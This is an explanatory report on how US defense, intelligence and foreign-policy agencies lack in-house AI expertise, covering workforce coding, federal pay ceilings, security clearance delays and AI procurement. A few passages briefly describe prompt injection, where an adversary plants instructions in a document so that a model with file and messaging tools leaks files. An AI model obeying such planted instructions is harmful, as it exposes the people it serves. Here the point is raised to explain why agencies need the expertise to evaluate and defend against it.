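# Technical expertise gaps in defense, intelligence and foreign-policy agencies

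## What expertise the agencies need and how the gap is measured

Defense departments, intelligence agencies and foreign ministries have to judge, buy and respond to artificial intelligence (AI), while most of the people who understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that make them. An agency's expertise gap is the difference between the technical knowledge its decisions require and the knowledge its own staff have. The gap matters most with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. The best public evidence comes from the United States, and mostly from audits of its Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War. (An executive order of September 2026 tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence";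 the two terms cover the same systems.)

In-house expertise is knowledge that an agency's own employees or service members have. Contractors, meaning the companies an agency pays for work and those companies' employees, may know far more, but their knowledge can leave when the contract ends. Employees and contractors both need a security clearance before they handle classified information. A clearance is the government's formal finding that a person may see such information, and it follows a background investigation that can last months.

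### What one decision requires

Suppose a company offers the Pentagon a new frontier model for a classified network, which carries secret or top secret information and has no link to the internet. Analysts would use the model to summarize intelligence reports, and an official has to approve or refuse it. The company supplies test scores, but the official needs to know whether they are relevant to that task, since a model can do very well on published exams and still drop a "not" from a summary or cite a report that does not exist. Finding out requires an evaluation, which is structured testing of what a model can do, how it fails and what harm it could enable. Someone has to build that test from the agency's own documents, run it inside the network and decide how many errors analysts can tolerate.

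A model can also be a security risk, because an adversary who expects it to read a document can plant instructions there. The damage depends on what the model is allowed to do. A model that only drafts text can mislead a reader, but one that can also search files and send messages can leak those files. The contract might let the company swap in a newer version without a new test, or the company's usage policy might forbid something the military intends to do. Rejecting a model also has drawbacks, because analysts go on working without it and a rival may already have an equivalent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) that the department issued an AI strategy in January 2026 that puts speed first and calls for models free of usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications.

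Officials who run AI projects struggle with parts of this. GAO asked 10 military services, commands and defense agencies about one AI project each. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Air Force said its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics, and the Marine Corps said the department's tools for responsible AI were not available in the classified environment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the 10 officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment. The department reported 378 AI uses in February 2026, and GAO warns against generalizing from these 10 projects, but the answers show that even project teams sometimes lack information an approving official would want. Such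 gaps matter more as more people use AI. The Pentagon's Emil Michael said 80,000 people used GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI tools, in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*.

### Four kinds of knowledge

The official in this example draws on four kinds of knowledge, and few people have all of them.

Building knowledge is the ability to design, train and modify models. A defense ministry doesn't need it to approve a commercial product, but some agencies do need it because they build specialized systems or direct those who do. Project Maven, for example, which the Pentagon started in 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the armed forces' laboratories, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency all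 do this kind of technical AI work and need people who could hold a similar job in industry.

People who know how to evaluate models can design a test, notice when a model has passed it for the wrong reason, and say what the result predicts about the model in use. Every agency that fields a model needs some of this expertise, especially the armed services and the intelligence agencies, whose data and tasks outsiders often cannot see. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) tests frontier models for the whole government, but a military command still has to find out how a model performs on its own network.

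Agencies need program managers, contracting officers, lawyers and network engineers to buy and integrate a model. These staff write the requirement, negotiate rights to data and updates, connect the model to other systems and arrange for its removal if it fails. Even a foreign ministry that only wants a translation tool has to do this work. Demand for these skills is rising. Reported AI use across US federal agencies more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which urges agencies to collect and apply lessons from past purchases.

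Strategic judgment is the ability to assess what a model's abilities mean for the balance of power between states. An intelligence analyst needs it to estimate how far a rival's AI has advanced, a diplomat to tell whether the other side could secretly break a proposed limit on AI, and a military planner to decide which plans a new capability has made obsolete. Foreign ministries need this kind of expertise most and knowledge of how to build models least. But strategic judgment depends on skill in evaluation, since an analyst who cannot tell a strong test result from a weak one will misjudge both foreign and domestic models.

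### The smart buyer

A smart buyer is an agency that can specify, test and reject what it buys, even if it could not build it. In the network example, the agency could leave development to the company but would need its own staff for evaluation, buying and integration. An agency without such staff can still compare prices and promises, but it cannot discover that a promise is wrong before its analysts rely on it.

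The theory behind this comes from research on companies. In a 1990 paper, the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal described "absorptive capacity", an organization's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the organization already knows. A firm's own research therefore produces inventions and also helps the firm learn from other people's. Data on American manufacturers fitted the argument. The firms' research spending varied with how hard outside knowledge was to learn from, as one would expect if they did research partly to learn.

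Cohen and Levinthal doubted that an organization could buy absorptive capacity by hiring consultants, because much of the useful knowledge concerns the organization's own routines and needs, which outsiders learn slowly. They also doubted that one well-informed person who brings in outside knowledge would be enough, because that person's colleagues may know too little to understand it. Both concerns apply to government. A single AI adviser in a minister's office, for example, would be in the second position.

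The research gives good grounds to think that an agency needs some technical knowledge of its own, but it doesn't establish how much. Economists can compare firms' profits and research budgets, but they have no similar measure of a defense ministry's judgment. An agency can also borrow knowledge in ways a firm would not, by asking a national laboratory or another department to run its tests. People who accept the smart-buyer idea still disagree about how much expertise an agency should have on staff.

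### Why the Pentagon could not count its AI workforce

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to study AI and defense, concluded that the Defense Department's shortage of AI talent was among the greatest obstacles to its being "AI-ready" by 2025. The commission used "AI-ready" to mean having a common digital infrastructure, a digitally literate workforce and modern business practices that use AI. It also warned that national security agencies would remain unprepared to "buy, build, and use AI" without more digital experts. Neither statement includes an estimate of the size of the shortage.

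GAO tried to establish the size of the Defense Department's AI workforce, and *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) explains why it could not. The department normally counts a workforce by writing a definition precise enough to decide who belongs, then entering a code for those people or positions in its personnel systems. It had finished neither step for AI. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, defines the occupation codes for civilian jobs. It had codes for computer science and data science, but none for AI. Each armed service uses its own codes for uniformed members.

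People who did AI work therefore held a range of other job titles. The Pentagon's Joint AI Center surveyed civilians who described themselves as doing AI work. Of the 93 who answered, more than a quarter were operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning and logistics problems, and some were meteorologists. The center also interviewed 16 defense organizations in 2021, and 11 said they had not started an AI workforce strategy partly because they lacked a definition.

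The department responded by defining work roles, each a set of tasks and the knowledge and skills they require, regardless of job title. In September 2022 it approved five for AI, each with a three-digit code: AI/machine learning specialist (623), test and evaluation specialist (672), risk and ethics specialist (733), adoption specialist (753) and innovation leader (902). The AI/machine learning specialist role alone lists 21 tasks and 50 statements of knowledge, skill and ability. Once personnel offices loaded the codes, the department could look up which positions require, say, an AI tester, compare them with the people in those jobs, and forecast how many more it would need. Separate qualification standards, not yet written in 2023, would set the training required for each role.

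Of the four kinds of knowledge, the codes cover building and evaluating well. Adoption specialists do some integration work, but none of the five titles describes a contracting officer who buys AI or an analyst who assesses another country's models. Even a complete count of people with these codes would miss many of those whose judgment matters in the example above.

By the end of 2023 the codes existed and the data systems could accept them, but nobody had the job of entering them. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) had briefed other offices on the work without assigning it. The CDAO had absorbed the Joint AI Center in 2022 and became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. Its officials told GAO that they wanted to wait for OPM so that the Pentagon's and OPM's definitions would agree. A 2020 law had required OPM to create or update an AI occupation by June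 2022, but OPM had decided that a single occupation would not suit agencies' differing needs and was instead preparing guidance on how to classify AI jobs. GAO did not accept this reason for waiting because OPM expected to finish long before the Pentagon could. One of the Pentagon's steps might take until January 2025.

GAO made three recommendations, and the department partially agreed with each. GAO's public tracking of them, last updated with news from the department in August 2024, gives this picture:

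| Recommendation | The department's plan | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility for defining and identifying the AI workforce | New guidance and designated managers by the end of March 2027 | Open |
| Set a timeline for the remaining steps | Code the AI work roles by September 2026, with additional funding | Open |
| Make the civilian personnel plan consistent with the department's strategy | A revised plan with pilot programs for hiring AI talent | Partially addressed; terms still differ between plans |

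As of September 2025, the department had told GAO nothing further. In October 2026, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on earlier recommendations, including that it assign responsibility and set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. It is unclear whether the department met its September 2026 date for the coding. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022 had already directed department officials to define AI workforce roles and assess requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

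### The hidden workforce

Without a count, the opposite of the commission's view is also plausible. *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues, 2021) argued that the Pentagon already employed more AI talent than its leaders realized and failed to find or use it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, working with the nonprofit research organization MITRE, interviewed 31 people in the armed services and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, then counted civilians in 12 occupations that AI workers probably fill. Those occupations employed about 157,000 people in 2020, roughly a fifth of the civilian workforce, up from 140,000 in 2016. The number of computer scientists had grown by 28.7 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for civilian staff overall.

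The interviews are good evidence that the services could not locate the technical experts they already had, and commanders relied on word of mouth. The Army had searched résumés and personnel files by computer and identified a "data workforce" of about 27,000 people. It also sent staff to Carnegie Mellon University for degrees in data science, but it was unclear whether their later assignments would use what they had learned.

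The figure of 157,000 is much weaker evidence, because it counts job titles. The largest group was information technology managers, and the count also includes contracting and purchasing staff. The paper acknowledges that it could not determine how many people in these occupations had AI expertise, and that it had no public data on uniformed personnel. Interviewees were found partly by referral, so the unanimous agreement among those asked about hidden talent carries limited weight. The paper's broad definition also explains much of its apparent conflict with the commission, because an agency can have many engineers who could learn to work with AI but very few people who could test a frontier model now.

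The numbers are also old. The department shed more than 78,000 civilians in 2025, about 10 percent of its civilian workforce, without consistently analyzing the effects, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Cut Civilian Workforce Without Consistent Impact Analysis*. Without the AI codes, it has no simple way to learn how many of them did AI work. A firm count is available for the division that promotes responsible AI, which had filled three of its 10 authorized posts in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

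### What the figures leave out

The government's experience with cybersecurity jobs suggests modest expectations for coding AI jobs by work role. In 2015, Congress told agencies to identify and code their cyber workers. A decade later, 17 of 23 large civilian agencies still lacked a uniform way to identify them, and 22 had partial data or none on their cyber contractors, according to FedScoop's *Cyber contractor workforce details a mystery to most agencies, GAO finds*. The GAO audit did not cover the Pentagon, but the Pentagon's AI work roles are part of its own version of the cyber framework that civilian agencies use.

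Finished codes would count the department's AI workforce, but the gap would remain unmeasured because no available figure shows how many evaluators or strategic analysts the department's decisions require. GAO's definition of the AI workforce covers civilians and service members but not contractors, who may supply much of the working knowledge. GAO also found in 2022 that the department's first inventory of its AI activities excluded classified ones.

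Skill is even harder to count. A tester with code 672 may have spent a career on software that recognizes vehicles in photographs and never have examined a language model that writes code and uses other programs. A staffing table also doesn't show whether that tester has the right clearance, has access to the model, or hears about the purchase before someone signs the contract. This evidence doesn't include even a staffing table for the CIA or the State Department, because GAO's 2023 audit covered only the Pentagon and some of its intelligence agencies.

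## Pay, hiring procedures and security clearances

Suppose an engineer who evaluates language models for a company wants to do similar work for a Pentagon agency in Washington. She answers a job announcement with a résumé, a personnel specialist checks it against the written qualifications, and a manager interviews her. If the agency selects her, it makes a conditional offer, which becomes final only when she passes a background investigation. She may give up when she sees the salary, while she waits for the offer, or during the investigation, which is usually the longest wait.

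An agency can lose an AI specialist before anyone with technical knowledge reads her application. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has no single occupation for AI, so the agency may advertise the job under data science, computer science or operations research, and she has to guess which title fits her. A personnel specialist then has to recognize her experience testing models from a résumé written for industry. By OPM's count, agencies took about 100 days on average to fill a job in the years before 2025, and the administration's 2025 hiring plan set a target of under 80.

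### The federal pay ceiling

Most federal office jobs fall under the General Schedule, a pay table with 15 grades and 10 steps in each grade. The grade depends on how demanding the job is, and employees move up the steps mostly through length of service. The government adds a locality payment to base pay. In the Washington area, this payment is 33.94 percent of base pay in 2026, according to OMB.report's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*. The law caps the total at level IV of the Executive Schedule, the scale for senior political appointees, which is $197,200 according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*.

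The ceiling matters most to senior specialists. Grade 15, step 10, the top of the table, has a base rate of $164,301, according to My Federal Retirement. Washington's locality payment would raise that to about $220,000, so the ceiling would cut pay by almost $23,000. By the same calculation, a grade 15 employee in Washington reaches the ceiling at step 6, and moving from there to step 10 normally takes 11 years and brings no raise. In Dallas, where the locality payment is smaller, the ceiling takes effect at step 8, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*. A new recruit normally starts at step 1, which is about $169,000 for grade 15 in Washington, unless the agency can justify more.

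Executives can earn more. The 2026 schedules from the White House (2025) allow up to $228,000 for the Senior Executive Service, the government's top managers, and set $253,100 for level I, the rate for cabinet secretaries. But these higher rates do little for a tester who doesn't want to run an organization. My Federal Retirement projects that General Schedule base rates and locality percentages will stay frozen in 2027.

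### What AI companies pay

Companies have to declare salaries to the Labor Department when they sponsor foreign employees for work visas. Business Insider reviewed such filings in 2025 and reported an average salary of about $292,000 for 29 technical employees at OpenAI and about $387,500 for 14 at Anthropic. The samples are small, visa holders may not be typical, and the figures leave out bonuses and shares.

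Shares can be worth far more than salary. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. At that average, salary and shares together would come to roughly nine times the General Schedule ceiling, compared with about one and a half times for salary alone. A few very large grants probably pull the average up, and employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale.

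No plausible change in civil service pay would match what companies offer leading researchers. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered one young researcher about $250 million over four years, which is more than 300 times the federal pay ceiling in each year. The government could realistically compete for an engineer whose company shares are worth a modest amount, or for someone who has already made money at a company and wants to do something else for a while.

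Federal conflict-of-interest law bars employees from decisions that affect their own financial interests, so an engineer who still owns shares in OpenAI could not help decide whether the Pentagon should buy OpenAI's model. She would have to sell the shares, obtain a waiver or stay out of such decisions. Shares in a private company may be impossible to sell on short notice, and staying out would defeat the purpose of hiring her.

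### Ways around the ceiling

Congress has given the Pentagon several special authorities to hire or pay people outside the ordinary civil service rules. The Cyber Excepted Service is a separate personnel system for civilian cyber staff in designated defense organizations. Those organizations can fill jobs without the usual competition and offer higher pay for some of them. An AI tester can benefit if her job counts as cyber work and her organization belongs to the system.

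The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 enlarged the system. The Pentagon's chief information officer told a House subcommittee that the change added up to 500 new positions for hard-to-fill, highly skilled jobs and opened the system to more combatant commands, defense agencies and field activities. Her statement, *Transforming the Department of War's Technology Ecosystem and Cybersecurity Program* (Davies, 2026), described the goal as salaries "comparable to other federal agencies", a much lower standard than matching salaries at AI companies. The department is conducting a three-year review of how it uses the new pay powers and whether they improve recruitment and retention.

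Better pay has not been enough to persuade current employees to join. Federal News Network's *Pentagon asks Congress for new tools to attract, retain cyber talent* (2026) reports that people who consider converting worry about limited career mobility, unclear pay incentives and the effect on their long-term careers. Some would have to compete as outsiders to return to an ordinary civil service job. Employees posted overseas could lose the right to return to their old jobs. New members also serve three years on probation, when they are easier to dismiss. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to ease transfers, guarantee return rights and cut probation to two years, and said the transfer and job-protection changes would cost nothing extra. It was still short about 20,000 cyber professionals, so 500 positions would cover 2.5 percent of the shortage even if every one went to a new hire.

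The Pentagon can also appoint "highly qualified experts" from outside government for up to five years, with a possible one-year extension. The law allows no more than 2,500 at a time and limits their basic pay to the top rate for senior-level specialists, which is also $228,000 in 2026 at agencies with an OPM-certified appraisal system. Extra payments can raise their total pay, up to a separate limit. At the top basic rate, our engineer would make $30,800 more than the General Schedule ceiling but $64,000 less than the average OpenAI salary in the visa filings.

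The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centers and some nonprofits, normally for two years and at most four. A professor can stay on the university's payroll while the agency reimburses some or all of the salary, so the General Schedule does not set the pay. This works well for computer science professors, but companies cannot lend engineers this way. Anyone on loan still needs a clearance for classified work. The Pentagon has not finished its AI job codes, so it cannot reliably count the AI specialists brought in under any of these hiring authorities.

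### The clearance, step by step

Clearance levels reflect how much damage a leak could do. Leaking secret information could cause "serious damage" to national security, and leaking top secret information could cause "exceptionally grave damage". Some intelligence is further restricted as sensitive compartmented information, which only people approved for that particular material may see. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND Corporation guide that Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues wrote for the government, divides vetting into as many as six steps.

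1. **Offer and sponsorship.** The engineer cannot apply for a clearance herself. An agency, or a contractor with its own approval to handle classified work, has to sponsor her, and an agency usually makes a conditional offer first.
2. **Forms.** She fills in a long questionnaire and usually gives fingerprints, and the investigation cannot begin until the fingerprints arrive.
3. **Initial screening.** The agency runs database checks on her identity, citizenship, credit and criminal history. It may then let her start work on a preliminary determination or grant an interim clearance, but it can withdraw either at any time.
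4. **Investigation.** An investigator checks her records, may interview her and contacts references. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does more than 95 percent of this work.
5. **Adjudication.** An official at the sponsoring agency weighs the file against government-wide guidelines and decides. Some agencies also require a medical exam, a psychological exam or a polygraph, which records signs such as pulse and breathing while an examiner asks questions.
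6. **Continuous vetting.** Automated checks look for new problems, such as an arrest or unexplained debts, for as long as she remains in a trusted position.

After a favorable clearance decision, an employee can see classified information only if the agency grants her access and she needs the particular information for her work.

Transfers can be much quicker. DCSA accepts an already vetted employee from elsewhere in the Defense Department within two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. The council, an interagency body that oversees vetting reform, does not yet measure transfers across the rest of the executive branch. Those can take longer because, as Walsh and colleagues note, one agency may accept a risk that another rejects, and an intelligence agency that requires a polygraph may still ask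 a Pentagon employee to take one.

### How long a clearance takes

From January to March 2026, the government took an average of 148 days to complete the whole vetting process at the high-risk level, which includes top secret, and 85 days at the moderate-risk level, which includes secret. The targets are 75 and 40 days. The averages, from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, cover only the fastest 90 percent of cases. The council projected little change for the following quarter.

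Official averages are longer for contractors' employees. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruiting site for people with clearances, reported DCSA averages of 243 days for an initial top secret clearance and 197 for a secret one. The top secret average consists of 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. These averages include the slowest cases, so the gap between the two sets of figures does not measure how much longer contractors wait. Hiring more investigators alone would not fix the delay for contractors, because adjudication takes longer than the investigation.

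Official statistics on clearance times have been unreliable. A GAO audit in December 2025 found that the official data left out some time at the start of the process. According to Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for employers, GAO also checked 42 timeliness statistics from seven agencies and found 36 inaccurate, a third of them by 20 percent or more. The sample was not designed to represent the whole government, and DCSA says it corrected its calculation for data from fiscal year 2025 onward. Still, official processing times may leave out days an applicant spends on the forms.

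Preliminary determinations shorten the wait for many people. They took an average of 24 days for high-risk cases and 11 for moderate-risk cases from April to June 2026, and the council estimates that about 80 percent of people undergoing vetting can start before the final decision. The estimate is rough because only about half of agencies had recently supplied data. People who start early may still be unable to do all of their work. An AI tester, for example, could design tests with unclassified documents but might have to wait months for access to the classified network where the model will run.

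### One recruit's first year

Suppose the engineer applies on January 5, 2026, and gets a conditional offer 60 days later, on March 6, which is faster than many agencies manage. The job requires a top secret clearance and pays about $169,000, the starting rate for grade 15 in Washington. A company offers her $292,000, the OpenAI average in the visa filings, and she could start there on March 6. The dates in the table below are based on the official averages, and the last column shows what the agency would pay her in the year after the offer.

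| When the agency lets her start | Date | Federal salary by March 5, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| After a preliminary determination (24 days) | March 30, 2026 | About $158,000 |
| After a final clearance, government-wide average for the fastest 90 percent (148 days) | August 1, 2026 | About $100,000 |
| After a final clearance, average for contractors' employees (243 days) | November 4, 2026 | About $56,000 |

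The lower salary costs her $123,000 in that year even if the agency lets her start at once. Waiting for a preliminary determination adds $11,000 to the loss, and waiting for a final clearance adds about $69,000 if she has no other income. In this example, she loses more from the lower pay than from the delay. But most applicants would keep their old job while they wait, so the delay mainly gives them time to change their minds. Their employer can raise their pay, another company can recruit them, and the agency cannot promise a starting date. The vetting process is also hard to interrupt and restart, and the council says many "otherwise qualified candidates" have given up on government work because of the process.

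### The Trusted Workforce 2.0 reforms

The government has been trying to fix the clearance process since 2018 through Trusted Workforce 2.0. The program replaces reinvestigations every five to ten years with continuous vetting. It also cuts the number of investigation levels from five to three, replaces three older forms with one questionnaire, and encourages agencies to let people start work after a preliminary determination.

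Some parts of the clearance process have improved. The average time for the fastest 90 percent of top secret investigations fell from 157 days in the last quarter of fiscal year 2025 to 67 days in April to June 2026, although the Performance Accountability Council's companion document puts the latest average at 60. The council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* reported that DCSA's pending cases fell 56 percent during 2025, to about 117,000. DCSA stopped offering the old periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, and the others are supposed to follow by September 2027.

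The reforms are far from finished. Agencies had collected only a little over 300 of the new questionnaires by June 2026. Pending cases rose again in the spring, partly because continuous vetting produces alerts that investigators have to follow up. The council rates its own progress on getting people to work faster as "fair" and on managing risk as "poor".

Much of the remaining work depends on a new computer system, the National Background Investigation Services. *GAO Warns of Ongoing Schedule Gaps in NBIS Personnel Vetting Program* (Collins, 2026) describes an early 2026 GAO report that found continuing problems with the system's schedule. In an earlier GAO survey, described in an article that the National Association of Federal Veterinarians reposted, 42 of 43 agencies said adapting their own systems, which they also have to do, was moderately or very challenging. About half said the reforms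 had improved their ability to manage risk when bringing in new people, and 27 percent saw no change.

### Citizenship

Only US citizens can normally hold a security clearance, which excludes some of the strongest candidates. Agencies can make narrow exceptions to give a noncitizen with rare expertise access to particular information, but this is not a full clearance. Noncitizens are also generally barred from competitive civil service jobs. As Jones explains, noncitizens who work for contractors cannot get temporary eligibility either, so a company cannot put a foreign engineer to work on a classified project while the case is pending.

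Citizenship requirements matter more in AI than in most fields because so many researchers come from abroad. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Among those working at US institutions, about 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and about 37 percent in the United States. A first degree is an imperfect guide to citizenship, since some researchers from China have become Americans and some people with American degrees are foreigners. The data also cover only researchers who publish, and companies now keep much of their work on frontier models secret. But a recruiter who can hire only citizens still has a much smaller pool than a company that can sponsor visas.

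Naturalized citizens can hold clearances, but the government's guidelines treat close ties to foreign relatives, governments or property as possible security concerns, so investigators and adjudicators may have more to review. RAND published separate guidance in 2025 on common questions from dual and naturalized citizens. There is a strong security reason for these checks, because a foreign government could pressure a researcher through family members, and knowledge of American AI is a valuable target for espionage. But they are a heavy burden for an agency that needs AI researchers who know China well. A noncitizen can still contribute to unclassified work, for example through a university contract, but cannot test a model on secret documents.

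### The 2025 staff reductions

The government's workforce cuts in 2025 were large enough to affect recruiting at every agency. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said about 317,000 employees left that year and about 68,000 joined. The administration offered employees several months of continued pay if they agreed to resign, dismissed thousands who were still on probation and eliminated whole offices. One of these offices was 18F, a group of technologists in the General Services Administration who helped other agencies build and buy software. The Pentagon lost 78,000 civilians in the same campaign, and the CDAO lost senior technical staff too.

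No government-wide count shows how many of those who left worked on AI, but the methods used to cut the workforce probably hit technical staff hard. A resignation offer appeals most to people who can easily find another job, and engineers with AI experience could do so in 2025. Dismissing probationary employees removes recent hires, and many agencies had only just begun to hire for AI. New specialists in the Cyber Excepted Service serve a three-year probation, so they would be exposed to such dismissals for longer than most federal employees.

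A research and analytics group at the Internal Revenue Service, a civilian agency, reported that in 2025 it lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, either full time or for part of their time, according to a GAO report that MeriTalk describes. The IRS had 126 active AI uses that June and planned more, but it had not identified the skills it needed.

Agencies that try to replace lost staff must then wait for security clearances. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, was trying to rebuild after its own staff cuts. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearances in September 2026. The cuts may also have made future recruiting harder, because job security was one of the few advantages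 the government had over technology companies, and engineers now have less reason to accept a lower salary in exchange for it.

### Is pay the main obstacle?

People who recruit technologists for government often say that pay isn't the only obstacle. Jennifer Anastasoff runs the Tech Talent Project, which helps bring technologists into public service. At a conference in November 2026, MeriTalk reports, she argued that mission and work environment matter as well as money, and suggested that agencies test whether they could hire an interested candidate within two months. About 11,000 technologists had expressed interest in government work through her organization. Arun Gupta described similar demand at the NobleReach Foundation, a nonprofit that places young technologists in public service. Its first program drew 250 applicants for 20 places, and later ones drew 1,300 and 3,000 applicants.

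These numbers are good evidence that many technologists want to work in government despite the pay, but weaker evidence about the people the Pentagon most needs. Filling in a form to express interest requires no commitment, and the applicants might have turned down an actual offer at a federal salary. NobleReach recruits people at the start of their careers, when the difference in pay is smaller. Both speakers lead organizations whose work assumes that better recruiting can succeed. The reluctance of existing employees to join the Cyber Excepted Service is better evidence, since they had a real choice and higher pay was not enough to persuade them. But they were already in government and were choosing between two federal systems, not between a federal job and one at OpenAI.

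Whether pay or delay matters more depends on whom the agency wants to hire. Pay decides the choice for a leading researcher with an offer worth millions, unless that person has a strong personal reason to serve. Months of uncertainty and the risk of spending the first year without access to the classified network could easily deter an experienced engineer who would accept $169,000. Agencies that need people who can evaluate models more than people who can build them have many candidates like this engineer. Faster hiring and clearances would also help agencies at every salary level, and they don't require Congress to raise the pay ceiling.

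Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, doubts that higher pay or faster hiring can close the cyber skills gap. She told the House subcommittee that hiring enough new people to fill it "is simply not an achievable goal", and she plans to retrain service members instead. In an interview with AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics specialists, she also pointed to partnerships for training in cyber and AI. Retraining avoids most of the clearance delay because service members who work on classified networks already have clearances. But a training course may not replace years spent testing frontier models, and an agency would still need a few experienced people to teach the others and check their work.

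## Procurement staffing and dependence on contractors

An agency waiting to hire engineers buys engineering work from companies, and it has experienced staff to do the buying. The Defense Department relies on industry for most of its equipment and software, and the law generally requires it to choose suppliers through competition. A losing company can formally protest the award. The department therefore needs people who can write a clear requirement, score bids by criteria published in advance, negotiate a price and keep a record that would survive a challenge. Only a contracting officer can commit the government to a contract, and contracting officers are trained mainly in law, pricing and procedure.

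Procurement skills are valuable, but staff learn about a product through proposals, invoices and delivery reports, most of which the seller writes. Most of their experience is also with hardware. Officials on the Army's Project Linchpin, which is setting up shared AI infrastructure, told GAO that buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the computing infrastructure needed to keep it running for years.

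Budget deadlines leave less time for technical questions. Money that Congress provides for a single year still generally expires on September 30. A study of federal purchases from 2004 to 2009 found that 8.7 percent of annual contract spending fell in the final week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the weekly average, according to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026). Information technology projects from that week also received substantially lower quality ratings. The data are old, and the ratings may be lower because agencies left their weakest projects until last.

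### One purchase, from requirement to renewal

In the earlier example of a model that would summarize intelligence reports on a classified network, procurement staff can run every stage of the purchase, but each stage also depends on a technical judgment that someone else has to make.

| Stage | Technical judgment | Who is likely to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Which errors matter, and how many analysts can tolerate | The analysts, with a data scientist if the agency has one, or a support contractor |
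| Market research | Whether any product on sale can do the job | Mostly the companies that sell the products |
| Choice of bidder | Whether a bidder's test scores predict performance on the agency's own reports | A panel of agency staff, sometimes with outside advisers |
| Contract terms | Who may reuse the data, and whether the company may change the model without a new test | Lawyers and the contracting officer, on an engineer's advice |
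| Security approval | Whether the model could leak files or obey instructions hidden in a document | The agency's cybersecurity staff, working partly from the company's documents |
| Monitoring | Whether accuracy has slipped since the last update | A program official, often from the company's reports |
| Renewal | Whether a rival is now better, and what switching would cost | The program office, often with usage data from the company |

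An agency needs an expert to choose among bidders because a small test can miss a high error rate. A model that makes serious mistakes in almost 6 percent of its summaries would still have about a 5 percent chance of summarizing 50 sample reports without one. If analysts read 1,000 of its summaries a day, almost 60 would contain serious mistakes. The agency would need about 300 summaries without a serious mistake to rule out an error rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, and the sample reports would have to resemble its real ones.

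Mistakes in the requirement affect every later stage. If it asks only for "accurate" summaries, the panel has no threshold to score against, the contracting officer has no specific standard to enforce, and the program office can't show at renewal that the product failed.

### GAO's review of 13 purchases

GAO found these problems in practice in its April 2026 report on AI purchasing. It studied 13 purchases in depth: four at the Defense Department, four at the Department of Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use. It also analyzed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed officials at those agencies and the Commerce Department.

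GAO grouped the obstacles into six areas: access to subject experts, rights to data and intellectual property, slow procurement, vague requirements and contract terms, testing, and cost. Officials at all five agencies reported all six, but this partly reflects GAO's method, which was to select the problems that most agencies had raised and then check them with the rest. Because GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, they can't be used to estimate how common each problem is, though they do show how a lack of experts affects a purchase.

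VA officials buying software to help process veterans' benefits claims struggled to set criteria for choosing among bidders because they had too little technical expertise. At the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, officials could not get enough help from data scientists and cybersecurity experts, which delayed their work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a tool that assesses disaster damage from aerial images but did not obtain the rights to share the results with other federal and state agencies. FEMA staff also noticed that the tool confused different types of dwellings. They told the company but kept no record, and FEMA extended its use of the tool by 12 months.

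One Army team rejected a company's offer to supply AI targeting software for a new infantry combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet. Contracting staff are well prepared to spot an excessive price. The weakness in the FEMA case was harder to catch because it was in the model's output, and someone had to test for it.

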